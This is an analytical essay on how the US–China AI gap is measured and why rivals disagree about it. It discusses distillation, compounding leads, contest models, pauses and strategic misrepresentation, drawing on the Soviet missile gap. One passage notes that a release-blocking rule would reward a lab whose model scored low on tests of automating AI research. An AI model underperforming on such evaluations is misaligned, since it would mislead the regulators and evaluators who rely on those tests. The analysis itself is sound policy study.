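Estimates of the gap differ most depending on whether they compare test scores or computing power. Bloomberg Intelligence, a financial research group, found that Chinese models were 6 per cent behind US models in performance in June 2026, compared with an average of 10 to 15 per cent over the previous year, according to ChinaTechNews's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). By October, the Chinese state newspaper China Daily put the gap at about 3 per cent in *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026). Over the same period, the gap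 in chip production was widening. According to the analysis that Anthropic cites, Huawei's output will fall from 4 per cent of Nvidia's in 2026 to 2 per cent in 2027.

So a laggard can expect to catch up soon if it measures the gap by scores, while a leader that measures it by chips can expect to pull further ahead. Anthropic focuses on chips and argues that the United States could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months if it tightened export controls and stopped rivals from copying American models. Anthropic would benefit from both measures. Nobody has a reliable formula for converting a ratio of chips into months, and the Bloomberg analysts say it is still unclear whether the American reliance on plentiful chips or the leaner Chinese approach will work better.

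### Turning points into months

Test scores are easier to convert, but the result depends heavily on the rate of progress. Edwards and Emberson found that open models trailed closed ones by an average of 8 points on Epoch's index. According to Epoch AI, the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI introduced the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. At that rate, the leader gains 8 points in about seven months:

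8 ÷ 14 × 12 ≈ 6.9 months

Models without this ability improved by only 6 points a year, and at that rate the same 8 points would take 16 months. The estimate also depends on the period measured. Epoch AI found that the best score began rising nearly twice as fast in April 2024, so averaging over the years before and after that date gives a slower rate and a longer lead than using only the period after it.

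Edwards and Emberson nevertheless put the lag at four months, not seven. They looked up when the closed models had reached the open models' level, rather than dividing the gap in points by an average rate of progress. The two methods can give very different results because progress comes in jumps. If a leader releases one model a year, each 14 points better than the last, then a month after a release, a laggard that has matched the previous model is 14 points behind. Dividing by the average rate gives a lag of a full year, but the leader was at the laggard's level only a month earlier.

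Both methods use past progress, but a negotiator would want to know how long the laggard will need to reach the leader's present level, which depends on how fast the laggard improves. A laggard that is 8 points behind and gains 14 points a year needs about seven months. If a shortage of chips slowed it to 10 points a year, it would need almost ten months. At 20 points a year, it would need less than five.

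According to Mozilla's figures, open models lag closed models by 4.4 months. Closed models double the length of the tasks they can complete every 5.5 months, so they can handle tasks 1.74 times as long as open models can. Open models double theirs every 3.9 months, and at that pace would reach the closed models' current level in about three months.

Extending such trends much further would be risky. Dborin's *Prediction* extrapolated from one Artificial Analysis index that open models would reach the frontier on 3 December 2026. Raschka's figure of 93 days, on a related index, is for that same date.

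People already base proposals on estimates of the gap. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) assumes that the United States will stay about seven months ahead of China, and notes that the incentives of countries entering an agreement may depend sensitively on this gap. A government might want quite different terms if the gap were four months or ten.

### What the labs have not released

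All these measurements compare models that outsiders can use. Raschka warns that labs may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. The true gap is therefore the public gap plus the leader's unreleased progress, minus the laggard's.

Suppose the leader's best public model is three months ahead of the laggard's. The leader also has an internal model four months ahead of its public one, and the laggard has one that is a month ahead. The true gap is six months (3 + 4 − 1). If the leader assumes the laggard has no better model than its public one, it will estimate its lead at seven months. If the laggard assumes the leader's internal model is only one month ahead of its public one, like its own, it will estimate the lead at three. Both sides have read the public data correctly and used accurate information about their own labs.

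Release policy can change the gap between publicly available models even when the labs' abilities haven't changed. Mythos Preview was unavailable to most outsiders, so a ranking of generally available models would have omitted it and made the American lead look smaller. A lab that releases each new model as soon as it works also looks stronger, relative to its true ability, than one that first spends months on safety testing.

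A delay between building and releasing a model also makes restraint harder to maintain. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, model two companies that can each race or pause, where racing too far ahead of safety research risks a disaster that would end both companies' profits. If each can see the other's progress immediately, a company that breaks a joint pause faces a quick response. In a version of the model where new abilities stay hidden until release, a longer delay lets a company build a larger lead before its rival can react, which makes breaking the pause more tempting. A laggard that knows this has reason to suspect that a leader's private lead is larger than its public one.

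### How copying hides the laggard's own strength

Laggards can also narrow the public gap by distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. A lab sends many questions to the leader's model and trains its own model to produce similar answers. This is much cheaper than discovering good answers by trial and error, and the lab doesn't need the leader's weights or methods.

Distillation can make the measured lag almost useless as a guide to what the laggard could do alone. If a laggard can always copy most of a new model's abilities within three months of its release, it will appear to be about three months behind, whether its own research would have left it six months or two years behind. The difference would show only if the leader stopped releasing models or found a way to block the copying.

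How much of China's progress depends on training on American models is disputed. In September 2026, US agencies accused six Chinese companies of doing this, but analysts told Osmonbekov (2026), in *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US*, that it was not the only explanation for China's progress. Chinese labs have also become more efficient with the chips they have. Anthropic credits them with world-class talent but argues that they have stayed close only by copying American models and evading export controls. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reports that chip controls and a crackdown on distillation could widen the gap to as much as nine months.

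For a handoff, the capability gap that would exist without copying may matter more than the gap on leaderboards. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) separate the Chinese capabilities that come from domestic chips, talent and data from those that come from the United States, including through smuggled chips and distillation. They want to know what the gap would be if American labs slowed down. If the leader stopped releasing new models, the laggard would have nothing new to copy from it and would have to rely more on its own research to surpass the leader's last public model.

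The sides can also disagree about how large the gap would be if talks failed. A leader that plans to cut off access to its models will expect the laggard to fall back, but a laggard that expects to get around the restrictions will not. The laggard knows roughly how much material it has copied from the leader's models, while the leader can only guess from suspicious traffic on its own service. Even the laggard can't be sure how good its model would have been without that material unless it trains another model without it.

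### Who knows what

Credible disclosure is a statement about one's own capabilities, backed by evidence that a rival has reason to believe. It can help only with things that one side knows and the other doesn't.

| Quantity | Who knows it | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Scores of released models on public tests | Both sides | Either side can run the tests |
| Rough size of the largest data centres | Both sides | Satellites can photograph them |
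| Abilities of unreleased models | One side: the lab that built them | Outsiders have no access |
| Training methods | One side: the lab that uses them | Even open-weight releases leave out the data recipe |
| Share of computing power spent on training | One side: the owner | A count of chips doesn't show their use |
| Number of smuggled chips | One side: mainly the laggard | Official sales figures leave them out |
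| Amount of copied material in the laggard's training data | One side: mainly the laggard | The leader sees only traffic on its own service |
| Results of a lab's internal studies of how much AI speeds up its research | One side: the lab that ran them | Labs can keep the results private |
| How good the laggard's models would be without copying | Nobody | The laggard would have to train another model to find out |
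| How fast each side will improve next year | Nobody | Past rates have changed suddenly |
| What a given gap would win | Nobody | No one has yet used a large AI lead against a determined rival |

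## Why the same gap can look decisive or minor

Even if the leader and the laggard agreed that the laggard was exactly six months behind, they could still disagree about how much that lead mattered. Each side would have to predict whether the lead would grow as AI helped to build better AI, and how likely the resulting gap would be to decide who ends up in control.

### How a lead compounds

A lead compounds if being ahead in AI speeds up further progress in AI. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, starts from an equation that recent work on this process often uses. Capability, A, improves at a rate proportional to some power of its present level:

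dA/dt ∝ A^r

The exponent r (unrelated to the r in the condition for a deal) measures how much existing capability helps to produce more. If r is 1, doubling capability doubles the rate of improvement, and growth is exponential. If r is below 1, the rate less than doubles, and growth is slower than exponential. If r is above 1, the rate more than doubles, and the curve reaches infinity in a finite time. Ord isn't sure anyone in the field expects capability to literally become infinite. The equation would describe progress only until some obstacle slowed it.

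Suppose the laggard follows the same curve six months later. If r is 1, the ratio between the two sides' capabilities stays constant, at fourfold if capability doubles every three months and 64-fold if it doubles every month. If r is below 1, the ratio shrinks over time, and if r is above 1, it grows without limit. In the table, the leader starts out four times as capable in each case.

| Time from now | Ratio if r = ½ | Ratio if r = 1 | Ratio if r = 2 |
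|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 1 month | 3.4 | 4 | 7 |
| 6 weeks | 3.2 | 4 | 13 |
| 12 months | 1.8 | 4 | Unlimited after two months |

The trailing side stays six months behind throughout. Both sides could agree on that and on today's fourfold difference, yet still expect completely different things by the end of next month.

The exponent r also depends on the scale. Ord's example is chess programs, which have improved at a roughly steady rate in Elo points, the usual rating. Elo is a logarithmic scale, so the same programs' odds of beating a fixed opponent have grown exponentially. Identical results would therefore give an estimated r of 0 in Elo points and 1 in odds. Measures of AI progress in general have this problem, and there is often little agreement on which scale is natural.

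### Is AI speeding up AI research?

AI labs already use AI in their research. Ord's examples include finding better training algorithms, speeding up matrix multiplication, writing code for new systems and running experiments to improve them. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, think that labs' use of coding agents may already be an early stage of self-reinforcing progress. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) concludes from preliminary evidence that software improvements alone could produce an intelligence explosion. Software matters most in the near term because a lab can use a better system for research almost immediately, while better hardware takes years to manufacture.

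In the RAND report *Decisive Economic Advantage*, Sytsma (2026) cites estimates by Eth and Davidson of how much software progress might speed up if AI took over the research. Recent progress has been equivalent to doubling computing power about every six months. With AI doing the research, progress might be three to six times as fast, with a doubling every one or two months. A six-month lag, which is a twofold difference at the present pace, would then be an eightfold to 64-fold difference.

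These multipliers describe a scenario that nobody has yet observed, and they do not show whether progress would keep accelerating or just move to a faster steady pace. Even a steady pace could be enough to worry whoever is behind. Ord points out that if AI made research ten times as fast, with no explosion of any kind, a year would bring a decade of progress at the human rate. A six-month lead would then equal five years of progress at that rate.

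Whether progress would keep accelerating depends on r. In a model that Ord takes from the economics of innovation, r equals 1 + λ − β. The term λ is at most 1 and falls if researchers working at the same time duplicate one another's efforts, while β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. If λ is 0.5, a β of 0.4 makes r 1.1 and the lead keeps widening, but a β of 0.6 makes r 0.9 and the lead fades.

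*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) states the same condition as a ratio. Growth is explosive if λ divided by β exceeds 1. The paper cites the most detailed study of software research, which found that the returns may be high enough, but the evidence is inconclusive. It also cites a survey in which the median AI researcher gave a 20 per cent chance of explosive growth within two years of AI matching people at nearly everything. Test scores have risen faster since April 2024, according to Epoch AI, but this doesn't settle whether growth will be explosive, because more money and new training methods could have caused the change without much help from AI.

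### What could hold a runaway lead back

AI researchers, human or artificial, need computing power to run experiments. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) shows that whether software alone could drive such an explosion depends largely on how easily extra research labour can substitute for computing power. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution. If it is above 1, a software-driven explosion looks at least possible. If it is below 1, a fixed stock of chips caps useful research effort, however many AI researchers a lab can run. An explosion would then require ideas to lead to further ideas so quickly that a constant human workforce could also have started one.

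Suppose labour and computing power matter equally and the elasticity of substitution between them is one half. Adding researchers without adding chips could then never quite double the amount of useful research. Ten times as many researchers would produce 1.8 times as much, and a thousand times as many would produce just under twice as much.

Work that only people can do may be another limit. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), the amount that better technology adds to research capacity in the long run depends on the smaller of two effects: the growth of effective computing power and the rate at which the human share of the tasks shrinks. A lab whose AI became vastly more efficient could therefore still spend most of its time waiting for its staff.

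A shortage of computing power wouldn't necessarily help the laggard. If experiments need chips, the side with more chips can run more experiments. An American leader and a Chinese laggard could both accept the bottleneck argument, yet the leader could conclude that its lead was secure and the laggard that the lead would never grow out of reach, and both might be right.

Ord's contribution is to consider how long each round of improvement takes, which he calls the generation time. If every round takes at least some minimum time, capability cannot become infinite in finite time, however large each improvement is. Rounds can take seconds (an AI rewriting the software tools around it), months (a better training method) or decades (a successor to today's chipmaking machines). Ord thinks it very unlikely that labs could bring these times arbitrarily close to zero. He considers it plausible that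 progress would accelerate as AI took over the research, settle at a much faster exponential rate, and eventually level off.

On such a path, the advantage from a fixed time lead grows and then shrinks. Suppose capability doubles every six months at human speed, then every month once AI does the research, and then stops growing at a ceiling. A laggard six months behind would trail by a factor of two at first and by a factor of up to 64 during the fast period. If both faced the same ceiling, the laggard would catch up six months after the leader reached it. The leader would have to use its advantage to achieve something lasting before then.

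Economic growth could make an advantage last. Sytsma simulates two economies in which gaps in technology, AI use and hardware affect one another. In each scenario, the leader starts six months ahead. The follower catches up if technology spreads quickly and hardware limits the use of AI. Under other assumptions, the gap persists but stays bounded. The gap grows without limit if the leader's technology improves itself, or if the leader learns enough from using AI widely to improve it.

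Across thousands of simulations with different assumptions, the follower was on course to catch up in about a fifth of runs, whether the head start was three months or two years. A longer head start mainly made the runaway cases more extreme. When investment responded quickly, the income gap reached a hundredfold within 20 years in 46 per cent of runs with a three-month head start and 62 per cent with a two-year head start.

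These shares are not probabilities, because they depend on the range of values Sytsma chose to sample. One parameter in the model determines whether a technology lead reinforces itself, which it does at any positive value. Sytsma sampled that parameter uniformly from −0.30 to 0.50, so five-eighths of the draws were bound to diverge before any other mechanism came into play. A laggard that preferred a range centred on zero could run the same model and get a more reassuring result.

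### From a gap to a chance of winning

Even if the sides agreed on how the gap would develop, they would have to convert it into odds. Emery-Xu and colleagues do this with a contest formula. If the leader's performance is k₁ and the laggard's is k₂, the leader's chance of winning is:

e^(mk₁) ÷ (e^(mk₁) + e^(mk₂))

Performance means a side's research capability minus what it gives up for safety. The parameter m measures how decisive a lead in performance is. If m is zero, each side has an even chance of winning whatever the gap, and as m grows, even a tiny lead comes closer to guaranteeing a win. With a performance difference of 0.5, the leader's chance of winning is 62 per cent if m is 1, 92 per cent if m is 5 and 99 per cent if m is 10.

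A disagreement about m alone can therefore block a deal. Suppose both sides accept that the gap is 0.5 and that each would lose 10 points by racing, as before. A leader that believes m is 5 wants at least 82 of the 100 points at stake, while a laggard that believes m is 1 will concede at most 72. The table shows the result for these two sides at other gaps, if the losses from racing stay the same.

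| Agreed performance gap | Leader's estimate of its chance (m = 5) | Laggard's estimate of the leader's chance (m = 1) | Difference | Does a deal exist? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 62% | 52% | 10 points | Yes |
| 0.5 | 92% | 62% | 30 points | No |
| 1 | 99% | 73% | 26 points | No |
| 2 | Almost 100% | 88% | 12 points | Yes |

The disagreement is the biggest obstacle to a deal at middling gaps. When the sides are nearly level, both expect roughly even odds, and when the gap is huge, even the laggard expects to lose. With these numbers, no deal is acceptable to both sides for gaps between roughly 0.2 and 1.4.

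Emery-Xu and colleagues expect m to be low when success depends on searching through many ideas for one that works, and high when the new technology is a further step along a known path. Their main example is the atomic bomb. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, so nobody could say how much an extra year of effort would achieve. By 1942 the range had narrowed enough for the United States to forecast how long the remaining work would take, and by 1944 the Manhattan Project had grown to 0.4 per cent of the American economy. The evidence is indirect because the researchers infer what governments believed about m from how much confidence officials and scientists expressed.

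A high m also makes cutting corners more tempting. If two sides are level and one gives up 0.1 of safety for speed, its chance of winning rises from 50 to 52 per cent when m is 1, but to 73 per cent when m is 10. Someone who thinks the race is decisive therefore has two reasons to expect trouble from a rival close behind.

### Would superintelligence be decisive?

Emery-Xu and colleagues apply their formula to the race to build a technology, not to what the winner could then do with it. For superintelligence, opinions on the latter differ widely. Delaney, who puts the chance of a decisive lead above 50 per cent, thinks the first country to build superintelligence might gain such a lead by outgrowing the rest of the world, inventing new weapons or finding a way to disable its rivals' nuclear forces.

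Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, name two conditions for a decisive military advantage. Superintelligence would have to bring an extremely rapid leap in military power, because rivals could match a gradual one or interfere before it was complete. It would also have to undermine nuclear deterrence. They argue that people who want the United States to race must assume both conditions will hold, but don't themselves argue that either will. Their examples are Leopold Aschenbrenner, formerly of OpenAI, who predicted "complete dominance" for whoever has superintelligence, and Amodei, who has called for democracies to seek "robust military superiority" through AI.

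The nuclear condition is very hard to meet. A leader that could destroy 99 per cent of a rival's 300 warheads would still face three. Katzke and Futerman observe that the United States might win an all-out war with China today but won't risk losing a major city to do it.

*AI and International Security*, a 2026 OpenAI paper by Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, describes how AI might meet this condition. Submarines carrying nuclear missiles are safe because they are hard to find. If AI sped up progress in undersea sensing tenfold from 2030, the field would advance by a century in ten years, and the last of America's planned Columbia-class submarines would enter service facing sensors far more advanced than its designers had in mind. The tenfold figure is an assumption. Pruet and colleagues report that AI shows promise in the search for superconductors that could help to detect submarines, but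 they report no confirmed breakthrough.

The commenter on Delaney's essay, who put the chance below 10 per cent mainly because of nuclear forces, also argued that drone swarms could be countered and that surpassing the best human hackers would be very hard. The hacking argument is weaker now, because AI has improved so quickly at hacking. According to Rendall and colleagues, Fearon argued in 2025 that countermeasures could defeat attacks on nuclear forces and that even superintelligence would struggle to overcome those countermeasures. Others they cite expect spies to make any advantage short-lived.

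A lead in AI may also prove minor because new weapons still have to go through procurement and production, which take time that a leader six months ahead may not have. *Don't Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race* points out that technologies from tanks to small drones have performed unexpectedly in war, and concludes that nobody can be justifiably confident of winning, though it allows that the gap could eventually grow so large that one side might dominate. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary whom Pruet and colleagues interviewed, thinks the military impact will depend mainly on how well armed forces absorb the technology.

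The sceptics have the better case against a quick military victory over a nuclear power, but their arguments are weaker against Delaney's economic route, which doesn't require disarming a rival. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* explains that if growth kept accelerating after AI matched human abilities, an early economic lead would keep widening. The leader could gain a decisive advantage without attacking anyone or breaking international norms. Nuclear weapons might protect the laggard's territory, but they wouldn't give it half of the world economy. The difference between 50 and 10 per cent may therefore come partly from disagreement about what counts as winning.

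A disagreement that large is enough to prevent a handoff. Suppose both sides are sure that the leader will build superintelligence first, and that each will get half the prize if this lead isn't decisive. A leader that puts the chance of a decisive lead at 50 per cent expects 75 points from racing, before costs. A laggard that puts it at 10 per cent expects the leader to get 55. The 20-point difference equals the combined cost of racing, so the only split both would accept gives the leader 65. If the leader's estimate were any higher, or the laggard's any lower, no deal would be possible.

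### Why sharing data may not settle it

Delaney and the commenter disagreed because they had different models of how the world works, not because either had secret information. Pruet and colleagues found something similar when they interviewed senior national security experts. None of the experts was confident of predicting the future of AI, and the technical uncertainty is deep enough to support what the paper calls "radically different, and often incompatible" visions of that future.

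Fey and Ramsay's argument against mutual optimism has little force here, because the two sides don't start from the same beliefs. A laggard that thinks the leader has misjudged nuclear deterrence learns nothing about deterrence from the leader's confidence.

More data on AI progress would be of limited help, even in estimating the exponent r. When capability doubles, the growth rate rises by about 3.5 per cent if r is 1.05 and falls by about 3.4 per cent if r is 0.95. The lead runs away in the first case and fades in the second, but estimates of AI progress are far too rough to detect such small changes in the growth rate. Ord adds that, outside the simple equation, whether growth explodes depends on the whole future relationship between capability and progress. Measurements over a limited period therefore cannot confirm an explosion or rule one out, though he considers them limited evidence.

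Sharing relevant facts that are now secret could narrow the disagreement. Ord suggests requiring frontier labs to report their generation times, which would show whether the rounds of improvement were getting shorter. A lab could also reveal how much of its research AI already does. Rendall and colleagues mention that one side may have broken into the other's computer systems without being noticed, which bears directly on whether a lead is decisive. But a laggard could learn all of this and still doubt that the leader will find its submarines. A demonstration would be the most convincing evidence, but by then the leader might no longer need a deal.

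### When shared doubt makes a pause rational

Uncertainty can also help, if both sides share it. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, May 2026) models two states that each choose to race towards superintelligence or pause. Pausing slows a state down but removes the danger that its own system will escape control. If a state races and wins, there is a 15 per cent chance of a catastrophe that harms both sides. Whether pausing is in a state's own interest depends on how bad this catastrophe would be compared with the value of a safe win.

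The chance of winning follows the same kind of contest formula as before. Roussel and colleagues' measure of technological uncertainty equals 1/m, so raising it from 0.1 to 0.2 lowers m from 10 to 5. The table applies their formulas to two equally capable states in a winner-takes-all race. A figure of 1 means the catastrophe is as bad as a safe win is good.

| How bad the catastrophe must be for a state to pause | Low uncertainty (m = 10) | Moderate uncertainty (m = 5) |
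|---|---|---|
| If its rival also pauses | 1.6 | 0.8 |
| Even if its rival races | 8.9 | 2.2 |

Moderate uncertainty makes both kinds of restraint easier because it lowers the reward for racing. A state that races while an equal rival pauses raises its chance of winning from 50 to 82 per cent when m is 10, but only to 68 per cent when m is 5. A smaller prize for the winner has a similar effect. If the loser keeps 30 per cent of the value of winning, the first threshold falls from 1.6 to 0.8 even with low uncertainty.

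The laggard is harder to persuade to join a mutual pause than the leader. With a capability gap of 0.1 and low uncertainty, the leader would join if the catastrophe were at least 0.4 times as bad as a safe win is good, but the laggard would join only if it were at least 2.8 times as bad. Moderate uncertainty lowers the laggard's threshold to 1.2.

Between the two thresholds in the table, a state would pause only if it trusted its rival to pause too, and would otherwise race. The model treats the contest as a single decision, although real states could change course as they learned more. Roussel and colleagues describe their uncertainty as doubt about whether superintelligence is possible, but in their formula somebody always wins, so the formula better fits doubt about whether a lead will decide the race.

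Roussel and colleagues conjecture that doubt about who is ahead would also favour a pause, but they leave it out of their model. Pruet and colleagues warn of the opposite effect, because a state that fears its opponent is about to gain an advantage finds preventive war more attractive. Doubt about whether a rival is about to gain a lead may therefore lack the calming effect of doubt about a lead's value.

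Doubt about how much a lead matters can help bring about a handoff only if the more confident side shares it. In the earlier example, both sides agreed that the gap was 0.5, but the leader believed that m was 5 and the laggard believed that it was 1, which put their estimates 30 points apart. If new evidence led both to halve their values of m, the difference would shrink to about 22 points, still slightly too much for a deal. If both cut their values by two-thirds, it would shrink to about 16 points, and a deal would exist. If only the laggard became less sure that a lead matters, their estimates would move further apart.

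## Why leaders and laggards misstate their position

A lab that knows how good its unreleased models are may not tell its rivals the truth, because leaders and laggards can both gain by giving a false impression. Whether they exaggerate their strength or play it down depends on what they want from the listener.

### Four ways to mislead

A leader may overstate its lead to get better terms or to persuade rivals that racing is hopeless. In the earlier examples, each side loses 10 points by racing. If the leader persuaded the laggard that the leader's chance of winning was 90 per cent instead of 60, the laggard would concede up to 100 points instead of 70. But the laggard might also believe the claim and act before the lead becomes decisive. A boast about being close to superintelligence could help to start the pre-emptive war that Delaney warns of.

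A leader that fears attack has the opposite motive, to look weaker than it is. *Feigning Weakness* (Slantchev 2009) uses the Korean War to show how a strong side can gain by looking weak. In late 1950, China moved more than 300,000 soldiers into North Korea, with orders to stand still whenever an aircraft passed overhead. American commanders thought they faced no more than about 70,000, and on 24 November they launched an offensive that the Chinese defeated. By hiding its troops, China gained surprise but gave up most of its chance of deterring the attack. Showing them might have stopped the advance without a battle, but it would have exposed them to American air power if the Americans attacked anyway.

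Regulation gives a leading lab another reason to look weaker than it is. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei proposes letting the US government block the release of models that outside testers find too dangerous. One of the four dangers he lists is AI that automates AI research, the ability that would do most to make a lead compound. Under such a rule, a lab with a model close to the limit would benefit if the model scored low on tests of that ability.

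Secrecy can provoke the attack it was meant to prevent. According to Monteiro's summary of *Known Unknowns*, an article written with Alexandre Debs, peace prevails in their model when states can see each other's military investments, because the threat of preventive war deters any large build-up. A state that can hide its investments may be tempted to build up in secret and present its rival with the result. The rival knows this and may strike without conclusive evidence. A leader that hid its best models could therefore face sabotage over a system it had never built.

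A laggard has reason to overstate its strength because a leader won't offer votes or computing power to a rival it expects to drop out of the race. Exaggeration can also help in the contest itself. Lindsey's *Military Strategy, Private Information, and War* describes how the Allies pretended in 1943 to have a large army in the eastern Mediterranean, ready to invade Greece. Germany moved forces away from Sicily, the real target. But the leader may respond to the exaggerated threat by speeding up or by cutting off the laggard's supply of chips.

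Finally, a laggard may understate its strength to give the leader less reason to race or impose export controls. But understating its strength also makes a deal harder to reach, because a leader that is surer of winning demands a larger share.

### Why the laggard ignores a free claim

In the earlier example, the acceptable shares ran from 80 to 100 for a strong leader and from 50 to 70 for a weak one. If the laggard knows which kind it faces and the two sides settle on the midpoint, a strong leader gets 90 and a weak one gets 60.

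Suppose the leader announces, "We are far ahead." If the laggard believed this, a weak leader could get 90 instead of 60 just by saying it. Both weak and strong leaders would therefore say it, so the laggard would learn nothing from the announcement, even when it is true.

True warnings can fail for this reason. On 21 July 1914, Russia's foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. Three days earlier, the German foreign secretary had predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg". Fearon explains that such statements had little effect on German leaders, who knew that Russia would have reason to make them even if it didn't intend to fight. Germany's chancellor, meanwhile, concealed how strongly Germany backed Austria and avoided asking Britain directly what it would do, because he didn't want to look like the aggressor. Britain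 may not have realised until 29 July that it needed to give a stronger warning.

A signal is informative only if a bluffer loses more by sending it than an honest sender does. A strong leader can always race and expect 80 points, so it gains at most 10 by being believed and getting 90. A weak leader would gain up to 30, going from 60 to 90. If any leader lost 20 points by sending the signal, only a weak one would find it worth sending. To be useful, a signal would have to make a strong leader lose less than 10 points and a weak one more than 30. Solving a set of very hard problems by a fixed date might qualify, if a strong leader could do it with a model it already had and a weak one would have to divert most of its computing power.

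Fearon's examples of costly signals between states include building weapons, mobilising troops, signing alliances and making public threats that would embarrass a government that backed down. Some of these work by creating a real risk of war, which a strong side fears less. The same method would be very dangerous in an AI race. Suppose the leader can make a threat that gets it 90 points if the talks survive but may cause them to collapse. If they collapsed, a strong leader would lose 10 points (90 − 80) and a weak one 40 (90 − 50). The risk of collapse would have to be at least 75 per cent to discourage a weak leader from making the threat. At 75 per cent, a weak leader would expect 60 points, the same as if it had admitted its weakness. A strong leader would expect 82.5 and still prefer to make the threat. The laggard would learn the truth from the threat, but the talks would usually then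 collapse and a race would begin.

A statement can be informative even if it takes no money or effort to make. Trager argues in *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy* that a threat can convey information because it changes how other states see the sender's intentions. That change is dangerous for the sender, so a state that threatens anyway is probably willing to follow through. A lab that announces a powerful hacking model likewise invites regulation and perhaps theft. But those consequences may be as bad for a weak lab as for a strong one. If so, the announcement would show only that the lab thought the attention was worth the risk.

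Reputation can also make talk more reliable. Fearon notes that his result changes if the same parties deal with each other often enough in similar situations. Labs release new models every few months, so customers soon discover exaggerated claims. But a handoff might happen only once, and a leader that gained a permanent share of control by bluffing would have less need for a good reputation afterwards.

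### Why states create secrets

In these examples, the secret already exists. *Strategic Uncertainty as a Cause of War* (Meirowitz and Sartori, 2008) examines where such secrets come from. In its models, two states start with no private information, each decide how much to invest in their military, and then bargain. Meirowitz and Sartori find that each state has an incentive to keep the other guessing about its exact strength, even though this creates a risk of war.

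Being predictable can be a mistake for a leader. Suppose a weak leader can secretly become strong by spending 15 points. If the laggard were sure that the leader had spent them, it would agree to give the leader a share of 90, which the leader could get without spending anything. If the laggard were sure that the leader had not spent them, it would offer 60. The leader would then do better to spend the 15 points, refuse the offer and race, which would bring it 65 (80 − 15). The leader gains by doing the opposite of whatever the laggard confidently expects, so it does best to be unpredictable. As a result, some of the laggard's offers will be too low to prevent a race.

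Lindsey reports that Meirowitz and Sartori also considered states that could perfectly reveal their strength, and found that this led to peace. In Lindsey's own model, a state with free and perfect proof may still prefer not to use it, because an opponent that knows its plans can prepare for them. Suppose a leader has found a hidden way into its rival's data centres. The leader has an 80 per cent chance of winning if the rival is guarding the wrong systems, but only 50 per cent if the rival knows about the weakness. By keeping quiet and racing, the leader can expect 70 per cent of the prize's value after subtracting the losses from racing. If it revealed the weakness and the two split the prize according to the new odds, it would get 50 per cent. It would therefore keep quiet and race unless the rival, still unaware of the weakness, offered it at least 70 per cent.

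In Lindsey's model, weak states may also hide their strength, so a willingness to fight doesn't show that a state is strong. A war can also begin because one side overestimates its opponent. That side may prepare for attacks the opponent can't make and neglect the ones it can. A laggard therefore couldn't safely conclude anything from a leader's silence.

### The missile gap

In the best-known bluff about a technological lead, Soviet leaders gave the impression that they were building and deploying missiles much faster than they were (Bird and Bird, *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*). The bluff followed two real achievements. In August 1957 the Soviet Union announced the successful test of an intercontinental ballistic missile, which could carry a nuclear warhead to the United States, and in October it launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. In February 1959, Nikita Khrushchev announced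 that mass production of missiles was under way, and CIA analysts accepted this as fact in a paper they wrote that June.

American officials had little evidence to check the claim against. According to a declassified account from the US Department of Defense, the 1959 intelligence estimate projected 35 Soviet missiles on launchers by mid-1960 and 140 to 200 by mid-1961. In April 1960, a small group of analysts reported that the Soviet test range at Tyuratam was the only operational site. That year, the Army and Navy still forecast about 50 missiles for mid-1961, while the Air Force forecast about 200. The CIA's figure was in between, and all of the forecasts were too high.

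The Soviet claims suited some Americans. Bird and Bird point out that the highest estimates came from the Air Force, whose budget was likely to benefit most from a large Soviet threat. John F. Kennedy used the supposed missile gap in his 1958 Senate campaign and his presidential campaign, blaming complacency and budget cuts for an American defeat in the missile race. The JFK Library's *50th Anniversary of the Missile Gap Controversy* describes him as the father of the missile gap in many people's eyes. The evidence was uncertain, and both the Air Force and Kennedy had good reasons to prefer the alarming interpretation, so they need not have been lying.

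Photographs eventually settled the question. American U-2 spy planes had covered the main missile test centres but not most of the places where the Soviet Union might have deployed missiles, so analysts could not rule out a large hidden force. In August 1960 the first successful Corona satellite produced more usable photographs than all 24 U-2 flights together. The following spring Oleg Penkovskiy, a Soviet colonel who was spying for the West, reported that Khrushchev was bluffing and had very few working missiles. By September 1961, with much more satellite coverage, US intelligence had sharply cut its estimate of Soviet missiles. The missile gap was in America's favour, and probably had been since 1959.

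Roswell Gilpatric, then deputy defence secretary, later told WGBH, a Boston broadcaster, that he and Defence Secretary Robert McNamara had reached this conclusion by February or March 1961. McNamara embarrassed the White House by mentioning it to reporters. On 21 October, Gilpatric announced the American advantage in a speech. The history blog Weapons and Warfare quotes him as saying that, after a Soviet attack, the United States could strike back with at least as much force. American officials also used photographs to brief NATO allies, and could be almost certain that Soviet intelligence would hear about the briefings. Two days after the speech, the Soviet defence minister told a party congress that the threat did not frighten the Soviets.

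Gilpatric's speech was more than a boast because Soviet leaders knew how few missiles they had and could tell that the Americans had found out. Khrushchev's bluff had lasted for years, but it had helped to widen the real gap. After the Soviet successes of 1957, the United States started or sped up about a dozen strategic weapons programmes at once. Sputnik would have caused some of this reaction without any exaggeration, so it is hard to say how much of it the bluff caused.

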